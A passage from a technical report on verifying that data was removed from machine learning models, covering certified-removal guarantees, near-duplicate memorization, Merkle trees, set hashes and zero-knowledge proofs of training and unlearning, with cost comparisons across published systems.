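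and that the same holds with removal and retraining swapped. It must hold for every dataset and every record in it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. If both are zero, removal is exact.

Suppose a test for whether the record is still present gives a false positive on 1 percent of models retrained without it. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, values that Guo and colleagues use in their experiments, the test can give a positive result on at most 2.73 percent of models after removal. At ε = 5 it could do so on 99 percent of them, so a developer that advertises "certified removal" without giving its ε has promised very little.

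Weights can be very close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a deleted record was used, so closeness is not enough. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each record affects a weight of its own, and that weight stays at exactly zero if the record is missing. If a removal method leaves even a tiny value there, anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the model was trained on the record. Their method corrects the weights in a single step and hides the remaining trace with random noise, which the developer must add during the original training. In a test on classifying scenes in photographs, this lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. In return, the model could support over 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, and each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation of a retrain.

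That experiment removed data only from a simple linear classifier, not from the large network it relied on, which was trained on public images. Extending the guarantee to the network itself is hard. The proof needs a loss shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, so that retraining has one answer and the distance to it has a known limit. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and without the forget set, training might have ended in a different one. The correction also uses a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which means 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Errors also build up over successive removals, until the developer has to retrain anyway.

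Another route is differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training that no single record can change the outcome much. A model trained this way can meet the definition without any removal step, but it usually loses accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, with ε of about 0.1 and support for ten removals, Guo and colleagues' fully private network reached 22.7 percent accuracy, while a hybrid combining a private network with their removal method reached 71.2 percent. The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows. Under the standard rule, an ε of 0.1 for one document becomes 20 for a set of 200, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 485 million.

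Even a strong certificate describes a procedure across all its possible runs, but the verifier has only one model from one run. Thudi and colleagues therefore say someone must also check that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

### Which documents count as the record

Because hashes match only exact copies, a developer could remove the 200 listed files, prove that their hashes are gone, and still train on the same articles with different line breaks. Eisenhofer and colleagues propose a scheme in which the developer proves that it ran an agreed procedure and every record has a unique identifier. They don't address the case where a deleted record returns under a new identifier, which they point out is hard to tell apart from an honest user submitting the same or similar data.

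Most copies have innocent origins. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) note in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that people ask developers to remove a song or a book without knowing which documents contain it. In one training corpus, they found text matching Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. They also show its lyrics in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Their search undercounts copies because a changed capital letter or space can break a match, and it misses paraphrases and translations.

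Even full retraining can fail because of these leftovers. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word (a token is a word or part of one). They deleted every exact match from the data and retrained from scratch, but the new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the passages. They searched the data for a random sample of these completed passages and found near-duplicates of every one. A stricter filter, which deleted text sharing any five consecutive tokens with a passage, reduced the figure to about 1 percent. As filtering got stricter, the passages the models could still complete were increasingly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

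Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They inserted 100-token passages into books, ten times each, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books, and tested how well an outsider could tell inserted passages from unused ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.59 for a single copy, 0.90 for ten exact copies, and 0.87 when the copies differed from the original in four tokens, so altered copies had nearly as much effect as exact ones. In The Pile, a widely used training dataset, almost 30 percent of repeated passages also had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

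Models can also learn a text from deliberately disguised copies. Liu and colleagues trained models on versions of a text with random capitals, or with random tokens in place of half the original ones. Many of the models, including one with only half a billion weights, learned to reproduce the original, although a search for matching sequences would have missed the training versions.

An order to remove data should therefore say how similar a document must be to a listed one to count. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats near-duplicates as part of the training data. It defines them as texts whose difference, measured for example by the number of edits between them, is within a set tolerance. At zero tolerance, only exact copies count. With a tolerance of a few edits, the 200 listed documents might have another 1,000 near-copies that the developer would also have to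 remove.

A generous tolerance can also catch other people's work. Jha and colleagues found that about 20 percent of The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" matched a corpus older than the song, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910. They also used a keyword search to choose forget sets for 50 works at a time, and applied an unlearning method to six models. On average, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 21 percent for the requested works and by 23 percent for works nobody had asked to remove. A verifier should ask for the search rule that produced a forget set as well as the list itself, since a poor rule can miss much of the target and damage the rest of the model.

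### Hazardous knowledge is not a list of records

For dangerous knowledge, the developer may have no list of data to remove. Bogen and colleagues explain that removal works on particular pieces of training data and cannot target a general pattern that a model has learned from many of them, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. A chemistry textbook, a patent and a safety manual may each contribute to that pattern. If the developer removes them all, the model loses much ordinary chemistry, but if it removes only the most explicit documents, the model may still be able to infer what is missing.

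Researchers often write the forget set themselves. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) notes that this happens when the information to be removed exists only as a high-level concept. *RepSelect* (2026) starts from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, keeps 189 biology questions with short answers, and uses three generated sentences for each. These 567 sentences can help steer an unlearning method, but they may never have appeared in the model's training data. A developer might therefore be able to prove, even before unlearning anything, that its training set contains none of them.

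A developer can more usefully prove that it removed every document flagged by an agreed filter. This would show that it followed the procedure, but not that the filter caught enough. To find that out, the verifier has to test what the model can do and how much further training would restore the capability that the filtering was meant to remove.

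## Committing to the training data so that a deletion can be checked

If a developer says it has removed 200 newspaper articles from a training set of 10 million documents, the newspaper will want to confirm that the articles were in the old set, that they are missing from the new one, and that the developer changed nothing else. It can do this only if the developer fixed the contents of the old set before the dispute began. Suppose the developer publishes a commitment to its data on 1 March, trains its model, and receives the newspaper's deletion request on 1 June.

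### Merkle trees for presence and absence

With a Merkle tree, the developer can give the newspaper a short proof that an article was on the March list. Ten million is between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so the path from a document to the root contains about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The developer has to keep the whole tree to answer such requests, but its roughly 20 million hashes take up only about 640 megabytes.

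Small design choices can weaken the commitment. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a Merkle tree to record which data a developer declared for a model. When a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one is duplicated. A list of three documents therefore has the same root as a list of four that repeats the third at the end, so the developer should publish the number of documents along with the root.

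To be able to prove that a document is absent, the developer sorts the list by hash before building the tree. If the list holds three documents with hashes 17, 42 and 88, and someone asks about a document that hashes to 60, the developer presents 42 and 88 with their paths, which show that the two are adjacent. Nothing can lie between adjacent entries in a sorted list, so 60 is absent. For one of the newspaper's articles, the two neighbouring hashes and their paths take up about 1.6 kilobytes.

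This argument fails if the developer never sorted the list. In the order 42, 88, 60, the first two hashes are side by side, so the developer could use them to "prove" that the document with hash 60 is absent, even though it is third in the list. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the whole list is in order. An auditor could read all 10 million hashes, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof that they are sorted.

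A sparse Merkle tree removes the need to check the order. It has a slot for every possible hash value, and nearly all slots stay empty. A document's hash determines its slot, so a path showing that this slot is empty proves that the document is absent. Anyone who later reads training data from the tree must check that each document is in its proper slot, because otherwise the developer could hide a document in the wrong slot.

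*Sparse Merkle Tree*, from the blockchain project Solana, describes a sparse tree that stops anyone from making the same withdrawal twice. The operator must prove that a withdrawal's number is absent under the current root and present under the new one. For a deletion, the developer would prove that an article is present under the current root and absent under the new one. If the same neighbouring hashes produce the old root when the article's slot is full and the new root when it is empty, nothing else in the tree has changed. Two hundred such proofs would take up roughly 150 kilobytes.

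Blockchain engineers often find that these trees require too much computation. Littley, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Garcia object in *Block Update Digests* that every new block requires updating a tree that covers millions of accounts. An AI developer changes its training set far less often, so this matters much less. Removing 200 articles means recomputing fewer than 5,000 hashes.

### Set hashes

A set hash makes the deletion itself a matter of subtraction. The developer turns each document *d* into a number *h(d)* with an ordinary hash function, then adds up the numbers for the whole dataset *D*:

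H(D) = sum of h(d) for every document d in D, modulo q

"Modulo *q*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*. If three documents hash to 17, 42 and 88 and *q* is 101, the total is 147 and the set hash is 46. To remove the second document, the developer subtracts 42, which leaves 4. Hashing the other two from scratch gives the same answer, since 17 + 88 = 105 and the remainder is 4.

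The newspaper can do this calculation without the developer's help and without seeing any of the other 9,999,800 documents. It hashes its own 200 articles, subtracts the results from the March value, and compares the answer with the value the developer publishes after the deletion. If the articles were on the March list and *q* is large enough, a match shows that the new list is the old one minus exactly those articles.

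Set hashes also make it easy to catch up on a series of changes. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes using them to secure database updates sent across a large network. A machine that has missed several updates can apply them all and check only the final hash, whereas separate signatures would require a check for every update. If a developer handles deletion requests every week, a regulator could likewise apply several weeks of deletions and check only the final hash.

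A set hash can also tie the dataset to a training log, because the order of addition doesn't matter. If the developer hashes each of its 100,000 batches of 100 documents, the batch hashes from one full pass must add up to H(D). If the log omits a declared document or includes an undeclared one, the total will be wrong. Replay checks, which re-run sampled training steps, also require the developer to commit to its batches.

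However, subtraction gives a valid-looking hash even if the document was never in the set. Subtracting a document that hashes to 60 from 46 gives −14, or 87 modulo 101, which looks like any other set hash. Meta (2025) warns in the comments to its published code that the removal function does not check whether the item was ever added. The newspaper should therefore ask for a Merkle path to each article before the subtraction. It also needs to know how many times each article was listed, because subtracting one copy of a document that appears three times leaves two behind.

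A set hash can't prove that a document is absent, either. Modulo 101, both 17 + 88 and 42 + 63 equal 4, so someone who sees only the 4 can't rule out that the document hashing to 42 is still in the list. A large *q* prevents the developer from finding two lists with the same hash, but the verifier still can't tell from the hash which list the developer used. *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (Prumo, Cesena and colleagues, 2024) adopts a set hash for all of Solana's accounts and lists the lack of inclusion and exclusion proofs as its drawback. A developer that wants both simple deletion and answers about individual documents needs a set hash, a tree, and evidence that the two cover the same list.

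### How large a set hash has to be

The toy modulus is far too small to be secure. The hashes 17, 42 and 42 add up to 101, which counts as zero, so adding those three documents to a list that contains only the document hashing to 88 leaves the set hash unchanged. To rule out such collisions, the designer has to choose both a good way of combining the hashes and a large enough size.

The idea comes from Bellare and Micciancio's 1997 paper, *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*. They wanted to update the hash of a long file after a small edit without rehashing the file or storing a tree of intermediate values. In their method, called "randomize-then-combine", a standard hash function scrambles each block of the file together with its position, and a simple operation such as addition or multiplication combines the results.

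They also showed that the most obvious operation, XOR, is insecure. XOR compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. It is very fast, but a set of XOR equations is easy to solve. With 256-bit hashes and a few hundred filler documents, a developer could work out which fillers to include to make the total equal any value it likes. It could then drop a pirated novel from its list, add those fillers, and still match the hash it had published.

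Ordinary addition resists this attack, but only with surprisingly large numbers. Wagner's *A Generalized Birthday Problem* (2002) showed how to find many hashes that add up to a chosen value. The attacker makes long lists of candidate hashes and keeps only the pairs whose sums end in a run of zeros. The attacker then combines the surviving pairs in the same way, lengthening the run of zeros each time, until the whole sum equals the chosen value. For a modulus of *n* bits, this takes about 2^(2√n) steps. At 256 bits, that is about 4 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can easily do, and the forged list would need about 33,000 filler documents. Wagner concluded that moduli may have to be at least 1,600 bits long, which raises the work to about 2⁸⁰ steps.

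That margin has since shrunk. *On the Regularity of the Generalized Birthday Problem* (Tang, Sun and Gong, 2025) gives an attack on the 1997 design that takes about √n × 2^√(2n) steps. Leaving aside constant factors, this reduces the work at 1,600 bits from 2⁸⁰ to about 2⁶². *Wagner's k-Tree Revisited* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed for a related attack on this family of hashes. For a hash called iSHAKE-256, the combined memory and time requirement falls by a factor of about 2¹²² if the attacker can use any number of blocks, but by only about 2⁸ if the number is capped. A regulator should therefore set a maximum number of documents and choose a hash size with a generous margin, since the commitment may have to last for years.

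A training set also differs from a file in that the order of its documents may not matter and the same document can appear twice. *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) adapts the method to such collections, known as multisets. Two of the paper's four versions need no secret key. The other two do, which suits a processor that checks its own memory against tampering, but a developer would need the key to compute its own hash and could then use it to cheat.

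Their memory checker could also be adapted to check what a training run reads. It keeps one running hash of everything the processor writes to memory and another of everything it reads back, and any tampering makes the two differ. A training machine could likewise hash each document it loads and compare the combined hash with the published H(D). The verifier would have to trust the machine to hash the same data it trains on.

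The main options compare as follows. At 128-bit security, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any computer.

| Method of combining hashes | Size for about 128-bit security | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, without a secret key | No size is enough | Simple algebra produces forgeries |
| Addition modulo one large number (AdHash) | At least 4,096 bits under Wagner's attack | Impractical if documents can repeat without limit |
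| Multiplication modulo a large prime (MuHash) | About 3,200 bits | Slower than addition |
| Addition of 1,024 small numbers in parallel (LtHash) | 16,384 bits, or 2 kilobytes | Large, and 65,536 copies of one item cancel out |
| Addition of points on an elliptic curve | About 256 bits | 10 to 100 times slower than LtHash, according to Prumo and colleagues |

The sizes for AdHash, MuHash and elliptic curves follow *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha, 2016). The paper's elliptic-curve program processed over 3 million items a second on one desktop processor, so 10 million short records would take about three seconds. Long documents would take longer to read and hash, but at these speeds hashing time is not a good reason for a developer not to commit to its data.

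LtHash, which Facebook and Solana use, turns each document into a list of 1,024 numbers between 0 and 65,535 and adds the lists position by position. Meta estimates its security at over 200 bits, while Prumo and colleagues rely on it for only 128. They hash the 2-kilobyte sum again to get a convenient 32-byte value. Nobody can subtract a document from the shorter value, so a developer that publishes it must also be ready to supply the longer one.

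The sums in LtHash wrap around at 65,536, so adding the same item that many times returns the hash to where it started, as Digital Asset's *LtHash16* notes. If documents can repeat, the developer in the running case could list 65,536 copies of one document, under 1 percent of its data, without changing the set hash. Giving every entry a unique identifier prevents this, but a deleted document can then come back under a new identifier.

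### Checking a subtraction on hidden weights

Similar arithmetic works on a model's weights. In amnesiac unlearning, the developer subtracts a deleted record's updates *u* from the old weights *w*, so the new weights are *w′* = *w* − *u*. Suppose the developer hashes a model by multiplying each weight by its own public random number and adding up the results modulo *q*. It repeats this with other random numbers to produce several totals. Since the hash, C, uses only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition,

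C(w′) = C(w) − C(u)

In the one-weight example, the old weight was 2.5, record A's update was 1, and the new weight was 1.5. In tenths, these are 25, 10 and 15. Multiplying each by the public multiplier, 9, and reducing modulo 101 gives the hashes 23, 90 and 34. The check passes because 23 − 90 = −67, which is 34 modulo 101.

If the developer also adds a random mask to each hash, and chooses the masks so that they subtract in the same way, the verifier can check the equation without learning the weights or the update. Bellare and Micciancio discuss a linear hash of this kind, based on a problem studied by Miklós Ajtai. It resists collisions only if the hashed values are small whole numbers, and its table of public multipliers grows with the length of the input. Bellare and Micciancio suggest generating the multipliers from an ordinary hash function, which would avoid storing a table for billions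 of weights.

Rounding is another obstacle, because developers usually store weights as rounded fractions and a rounding error in the subtraction would break the equation. The developer would have to do this step in whole numbers. Tiny numerical differences also change an ordinary hash, so Xu, Luo and colleagues round weights to eight decimal places before hashing them.

Even if the equation balances exactly, it doesn't show where the update came from. The developer could invent an update of 0.1, commit to it, and move the weight from 2.5 to 2.4. The verifier would see a correct subtraction, although record A's real update was 1. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to each record's update during training, and someone would have to check that each record produced the update committed for it.

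Keeping the updates would take a lot of storage. For a model with 8 billion weights stored in two bytes each, one complete update takes 16 gigabytes, so storing one for each of the 10 million documents would take 160 petabytes. Storing one for each batch would take 1.6 petabytes, but subtracting a batch's update would also remove the contributions of up to 99 documents that nobody asked to delete.

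### Proving absence without revealing the neighbours

A sorted Merkle tree can leak information about the documents that stay. Every proof of absence reveals two neighbouring hashes, and an outsider can test guesses about a patient's record against them. Adding the random value used in a commitment would prevent this, but then the person asking could not work out where her document would sit in the list. Set hashes also leak information, since in the toy case anyone who sees the values before and after the deletion can subtract 4 from 46 to get 42, the hash of the deleted document.

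A zero-knowledge set, invented by Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian, solves the problem with neighbours. The developer commits to a collection and can then prove, for any item, whether it is in the collection. The proof reveals nothing else, not even the size of the collection. If a hospital asked whether a patient's record was in the training set, it would learn the answer but nothing about any other patient.

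*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies zero-knowledge sets to training data. In the thesis, a bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained a model on stolen customer records, but can't publish those records to prove it. The bank posts a commitment to the records it has authorised, and the company commits to its training set before training. An auditor then checks every training record against the bank's committed collection. Each check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size.

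A regulator could use this method with either party committing to its documents. If the newspaper committed to its 200 articles and the developer proved that none of its 10 million documents was among them, the proofs would take 200 gigabytes and about 12.5 hours at Sharma's rates. If the developer instead committed to its training set and proved that it contained none of the 200 articles, the proofs would take 4 megabytes and about a second. The first version makes sense if the owner of the forget set needs to keep it secret, as the bank does.

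Sharma tested the protocol on a small dataset of credit card customers, with simple models and at most 23 features per customer. The protocol uses separate commitments to the data for proofs of training and proofs of membership, and it doesn't guarantee that both contain the same records. This matters for removal claims because a dishonest company might train on one dataset and answer questions about another.

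### When the developer commits, and who sees it

The date of a commitment determines how much it can prove. If the developer commits before training, it has to choose its list before it knows who will complain. If it commits after training but before the newspaper's request on 1 June, it still can't tailor the list to that request, though it may have left out anything it expected trouble over. A commitment first made on 2 June proves almost nothing about the past, because the developer can omit the 200 articles and then truthfully prove that they aren't on its list. If a model is already on sale without a commitment, a court can order only a late one, which would at least make later changes to the list visible.

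The developer must also show everyone the same commitment. Otherwise it could give the regulator a root for a list that contains the articles, and the newspaper a root for one that doesn't. A transparency log, which is a public record that its operator can add to but not rewrite, prevents this if those who rely on it compare what they see. Each new root of the log comes with a short proof that the log still contains all the earlier entries in their original order. The best-known transparency log is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites.

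Xu, Luo and colleagues get a similar effect inside a single company's records with a hash chain. Each entry's hash includes the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. A developer that controls the whole chain could still rebuild it from the beginning undetected, unless an outsider has kept a copy of an earlier hash. Publishing the final hash on a blockchain would provide a dated outside copy, but they leave this for future work.

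A developer could also remove the articles on 1 July, prove on 2 July that they are absent, and put them back on 3 July. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore require evidence that covers every later update to the dataset, and they provide it with a hash chain of deleted records. With a Merkle tree or a zero-knowledge set, the newspaper would have to ask for a new proof of absence whenever the developer publishes a new version.

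### What the developer can leave out or disguise

If the developer trained on 10,000,200 documents but left the newspaper's 200 articles out of its commitment, every proof that the articles are absent will pass. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders who hold the suspected data, as the newspaper does, can test for such an omission with data attribution methods, which estimate the data's influence on the model.

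The hashes also depend on how the developer divides its text into documents. In Meta's example, adding "Hello" and " World" as two items produces a different hash from adding "Hello World" as one. If the developer split each article in half before hashing it, the newspaper's hash of the full article would not appear in the commitment. The developer should therefore publish its rules for splitting and cleaning text along with the root, and the newspaper should apply the same rules before asking about its articles. Very short passages will still cause problems because, as Shen and colleagues note, the answer to a membership query depends on how long and how distinctive the text is.

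A developer can also use identifiers to get around a proof of absence. Suppose the document hashing to 42 is entry number 2, and the hash covers both the number and the text. After deleting it, the developer adds the same text as entry number 9, which hashes to 63. The set hash goes from 4 to 67, and a sorted tree will correctly show that 42 is absent, even though its text is back in the dataset. The ledger from Xu, Luo and colleagues has a more basic weakness. Its dataset root covers only the documents' identifiers, so a developer could replace the text behind an identifier without changing the root.

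Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest entering every added record in a transparency log, so that others can compare new records with deleted ones. The developer could log two hashes for each record, one of the text with its identifier and one of the text alone. An exact copy of a deleted article would then have the same text hash as the original, and the verifier could ask the developer where the copy came from.

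Finally, the developer can commit to an accurate and properly dated list, then train on something else. The ledger's designers acknowledge that it shows only whether someone has altered the records, not whether the developer carried out the training they describe. A proof that the articles are absent from the committed list would be valid even if the developer had trained on them.

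## Proving cryptographically that retraining or unlearning was carried out

A commitment fixes which documents the developer has declared, but the developer can still train on something else. A proof of training shows, without revealing the data or the weights, that the developer produced the committed model by running an agreed training procedure on the committed data. A proof of unlearning likewise shows that the developer carried out an agreed removal procedure. Eisenhofer and colleagues combined the two in the first cryptographic protocol for verifying unlearning, which they posted in 2022 and published in 2025.

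A proof of the unlearning step alone would not be enough, because the model that step starts from may not have come from the declared data. A developer could also put deleted records back later. The protocol therefore covers the model's whole history, from its starting weights to its latest version.

### How the protocol works

Before training starts, the developer and its users agree on three functions: one to set the starting weights, one to train on new records and one to unlearn records. All three must always give the same output for the same input, so anything random, such as the order of the records, comes from a seed in the agreed settings. The functions also maintain a "state", which holds what is needed to remove records later. For retraining, the state is the training set, and for amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts a record's updates from the weights, it is the current model and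 every record's stored updates.

After each change, the developer publishes a commitment made up of four hashes. In the one-weight example, where A has the value 2 and B has the value 4, the hashes would cover these contents:

| Hash of | After training on A and B | After removing A by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| State | A and B | B |
| Model | 2.5 | 2 |
| Training records | A and B | B |
| Deleted records | None | A |

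The developer then proves that the change followed the rules. Each kind of change has its own circuit, which is the list of operations that the proof covers:

1. **Initialisation.** The developer shows that it started from the agreed state and weights, with both lists of records empty.
2. **Training.** The circuit hashes the new records, adds them to the training list, and checks that none of them is on the list of deleted records and that this list has not changed. It then runs the training function on the committed state and compares the results with the new hashes of the state and the model.
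3. **Unlearning.** The circuit takes the chosen records off the training list and adds them to the end of the deleted list. It then runs the unlearning function and compares the results with the new hashes in the same way.

Because the deleted list can only grow, and no new record may match anything on it, a deleted record can't return. The developer can also prove with little computation that a record is absent from the training set by showing that it is on the deleted list, which is a hash chain. For one of the newspaper's 200 articles, the developer supplies the chain's value just before the article and the hashes of everything deleted after it. The newspaper then recomputes the rest of the chain and checks that it ends at the published value. If the developer deleted all 200 articles together, the proof needs at most 200 hashes, or 6.4 kilobytes.

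The proof needed to check an old deletion against the latest commitment grows as further deletions are made, and would take 32 megabytes after a million of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, count this growth among the protocol's main weaknesses.

A newspaper that stops checking after its own deletion also has to rely on someone else to check every later update. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that an honest majority of users, or a trusted auditor who shares the results, could do this. A regulator could act as the auditor, since each proof needs checking only once.

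### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker should almost never win. Here the attacker plays the developer. It produces a series of commitments and proofs, and names a record it claims to have deleted. A second program, the extractor, has to recover the datasets behind those commitments, which ensures that the attacker had actual datasets. The attacker wins if every commitment and proof passes but the deleted record is back in a later dataset.

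Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that any feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. When the attacker deletes the record, its hash goes on the deleted list. Every later proof shows that no hash has been removed from this list and that none of its hashes are on the training list. To win, the attacker would therefore need either two records with the same hash or a valid proof of a false statement, and a good hash function and proof system make both infeasible to produce.

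The game doesn't cover two ways to cheat. It doesn't detect a deleted article that is added back under a new identifier, which Eisenhofer and colleagues place outside their scope. The protocol also doesn't show which model answers the public's questions, so a developer could prove that it had made a new model and keep serving the old one. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own proofs.

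### What the proofs cost

A circuit's size is usually measured by its number of constraints. Each constraint is an equation in which the product of two sums of hidden values must equal a third sum. Eisenhofer and colleagues began with linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. They trained on 100 records with 10 features each, in three passes, and then deleted 10 records by three methods. They ran all the proofs on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory.

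| Task | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on 100 records | 8.06 million | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Delete 10 by retraining | 8.10 million | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Delete 10 by subtracting stored updates | 0.62 million | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Delete 10 by reversed optimisation | 0.92 million | 53 s | 20 s |

The predictions and gradients for all 300 training steps need only about 6,000 multiplications. The other constraints, about 8 million, come from operations such as rounding results and hashing records. Reversed optimisation, which takes training steps that increase the loss on the deleted records, was the fastest method to prove because it needs no stored updates. Subtracting stored updates is slower to prove because the circuit has to hash all of them to check that they match the commitment.

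The proof system, Spartan, has another mode that shifts work from the verifier to the developer. In this mode, checking takes less than a second, but proving the training takes about 34 minutes and the verifier needs about eight minutes of preparation the first time.

Proving time rises quickly with model size. Proving the same training took 9 minutes 50 seconds for a neural network with two hidden neurons and 24 minutes 16 seconds for one with four, which has only about 50 weights. This shows that the protocol works, but this implementation is too slow to use on a language model.

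### Proofs for larger networks

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that can handle an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. For each training step, Kaizen uses sumcheck, a method that lets the verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Training involves many of these sums, such as a gradient that adds up contributions from every record in a batch.

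Suppose the developer claims that the values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, with x and y each either 0 or 1, add up to 11. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. The check goes as follows:

1. The developer adds up the values over y only and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, where the formula gives 30. The developer sends f(4, y), which is 9 + 12y, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 30.
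3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, where this formula gives 69. It then checks that f(4, 5) really is 69, using the developer's commitment.

A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value, and the error carries through to the last check. Each round handles one variable, so a sum of a million terms takes only about 20 rounds.

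If the developer sent a separate proof for every training step, the verifier would still have a lot to check. The protocol in Sharma's thesis requires up to 80 kilobytes of proof and half a second of checking per step for a linear model with 23 features. Over 100,000 steps, that would come to 8 gigabytes and 14 hours. Kaizen avoids this by using recursion, so each step's proof also shows that the previous step's proof was valid. The verifier needs only the last proof, which is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training lasted.

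*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) uses recursion for differentially private training and reduces the proof to 3 or 4 kilobytes. The system could make some removal guarantees easier to enforce, because differential privacy protects a record only if the developer adds the required noise at every step. The proofs cover each addition of noise, and the protocol generates the random seed in a way that stops the developer from trying seeds until it gets noise it likes.

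A developer using Kaizen needs 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a network with about 10 million weights. Another system, zkDL, runs on graphics processors and takes less than a second per step on 64 small images for an eight-layer network of about the same size. Because proving times vary so much between networks of similar size, a verifier can learn little from a proving time without also knowing the type of network and what the proof covers.

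### Proofs designed for removal

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the developer commits to the training set once, and then to a bit for each record, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it is removed. This avoids moving records between lists. The circuit multiplies each record's contribution to the gradient by its bit. In the one-weight example, setting A's bit to 0 cancels A's step, so the weight stays at 0 until B moves it to 2, as in retraining. At each new removal, the circuit combines the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1.

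This hides how many records the developer has removed, and the circuit stays the same from one removal to the next. If each bit covers only part of a record, the developer can also remove just that part, such as the pixels that show a face. The masking adds less than 2 percent to the number of constraints. For a network with four hidden neurons, proving a training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds, and the proof was 192 bytes long.

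Proofs this short come from a proof system called Groth16, which needs a trusted setup. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers used in the setup can forge proofs, so a regulator should not let the developer run the setup alone.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove that an XGBoost model was trained correctly. These models are large sets of decision trees that banks often use to detect fraud. The developer supplies the finished trees, and the circuit checks that each split was the best available and that the numbers at the ends of the branches are right, without replaying the training. It can check all the trees in parallel, although the developer had to build them one after another. For 100 trees, the proof took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast local network, using one processor thread. However, the developer and verifier have to exchange 52 to 154 gigabytes,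 and the proof convinces only the verifier who took part.

Melissaris and colleagues also had to write a version of XGBoost that uses whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, which computers round slightly differently depending on the chip and software, so there is no single correct record of the run to check. Their version came within 1 percent of the usual accuracy. A developer with an existing floating-point model can't add a proof to it and would have to train and deploy a whole-number version instead.

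The largest saving comes from proving a removal that involves no training steps. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) consider a company that supplies a model to phones, each of which adapts it to its owner's private data. If the company later has to remove something from the model, each phone (the prover) must prove to the company (the verifier) that it has made the change.

The company publishes a list of the weights that matter most to the forget set, and the phone sets them to zero. The phone then adjusts its other weights to preserve accuracy on its owner's data. The adjustment is the solution to a set of equations, so the circuit only has to check that the new weights satisfy them. For a vision transformer, an image model with about 86 million weights, the proof took two hours on a server and was about 400 megabytes. Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a full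 retrain would take 25 million hours, or about 2,850 years. They extrapolated that figure from small pieces of the computation, so it is rough.

A developer can also limit the proof to a small part of the model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), training changes only the adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a language model. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and recursion reduces the proof of the whole run to 4.1 megabytes. The drawback for a removal claim is that the original weights don't change, so anyone who detaches the adapters gets the old model back.

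| System | What one proof covers | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All steps so far | Image network, 10 million weights | 22 min per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| Sharma | One step | Linear model, 23 features | Up to 3 s | Up to 80 KB | Up to 0.5 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | All adapter updates | Language model with adapters | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB | 0.2 s |
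| zkUnlearner, by Wang and colleagues | One step with masked records | Network with 4 hidden neurons | 0.94 s | 192 bytes | 0.2 s |
| ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues | A whole training run | 100 decision trees | 19–53 min | 52–154 GB exchanged | During the exchange |
| ZK-APEX, by Maheri and colleagues | One approximate removal | Vision transformer, about 86 million weights | 2 hours | About 400 MB | 10 min |

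### How long a full training run would take to prove

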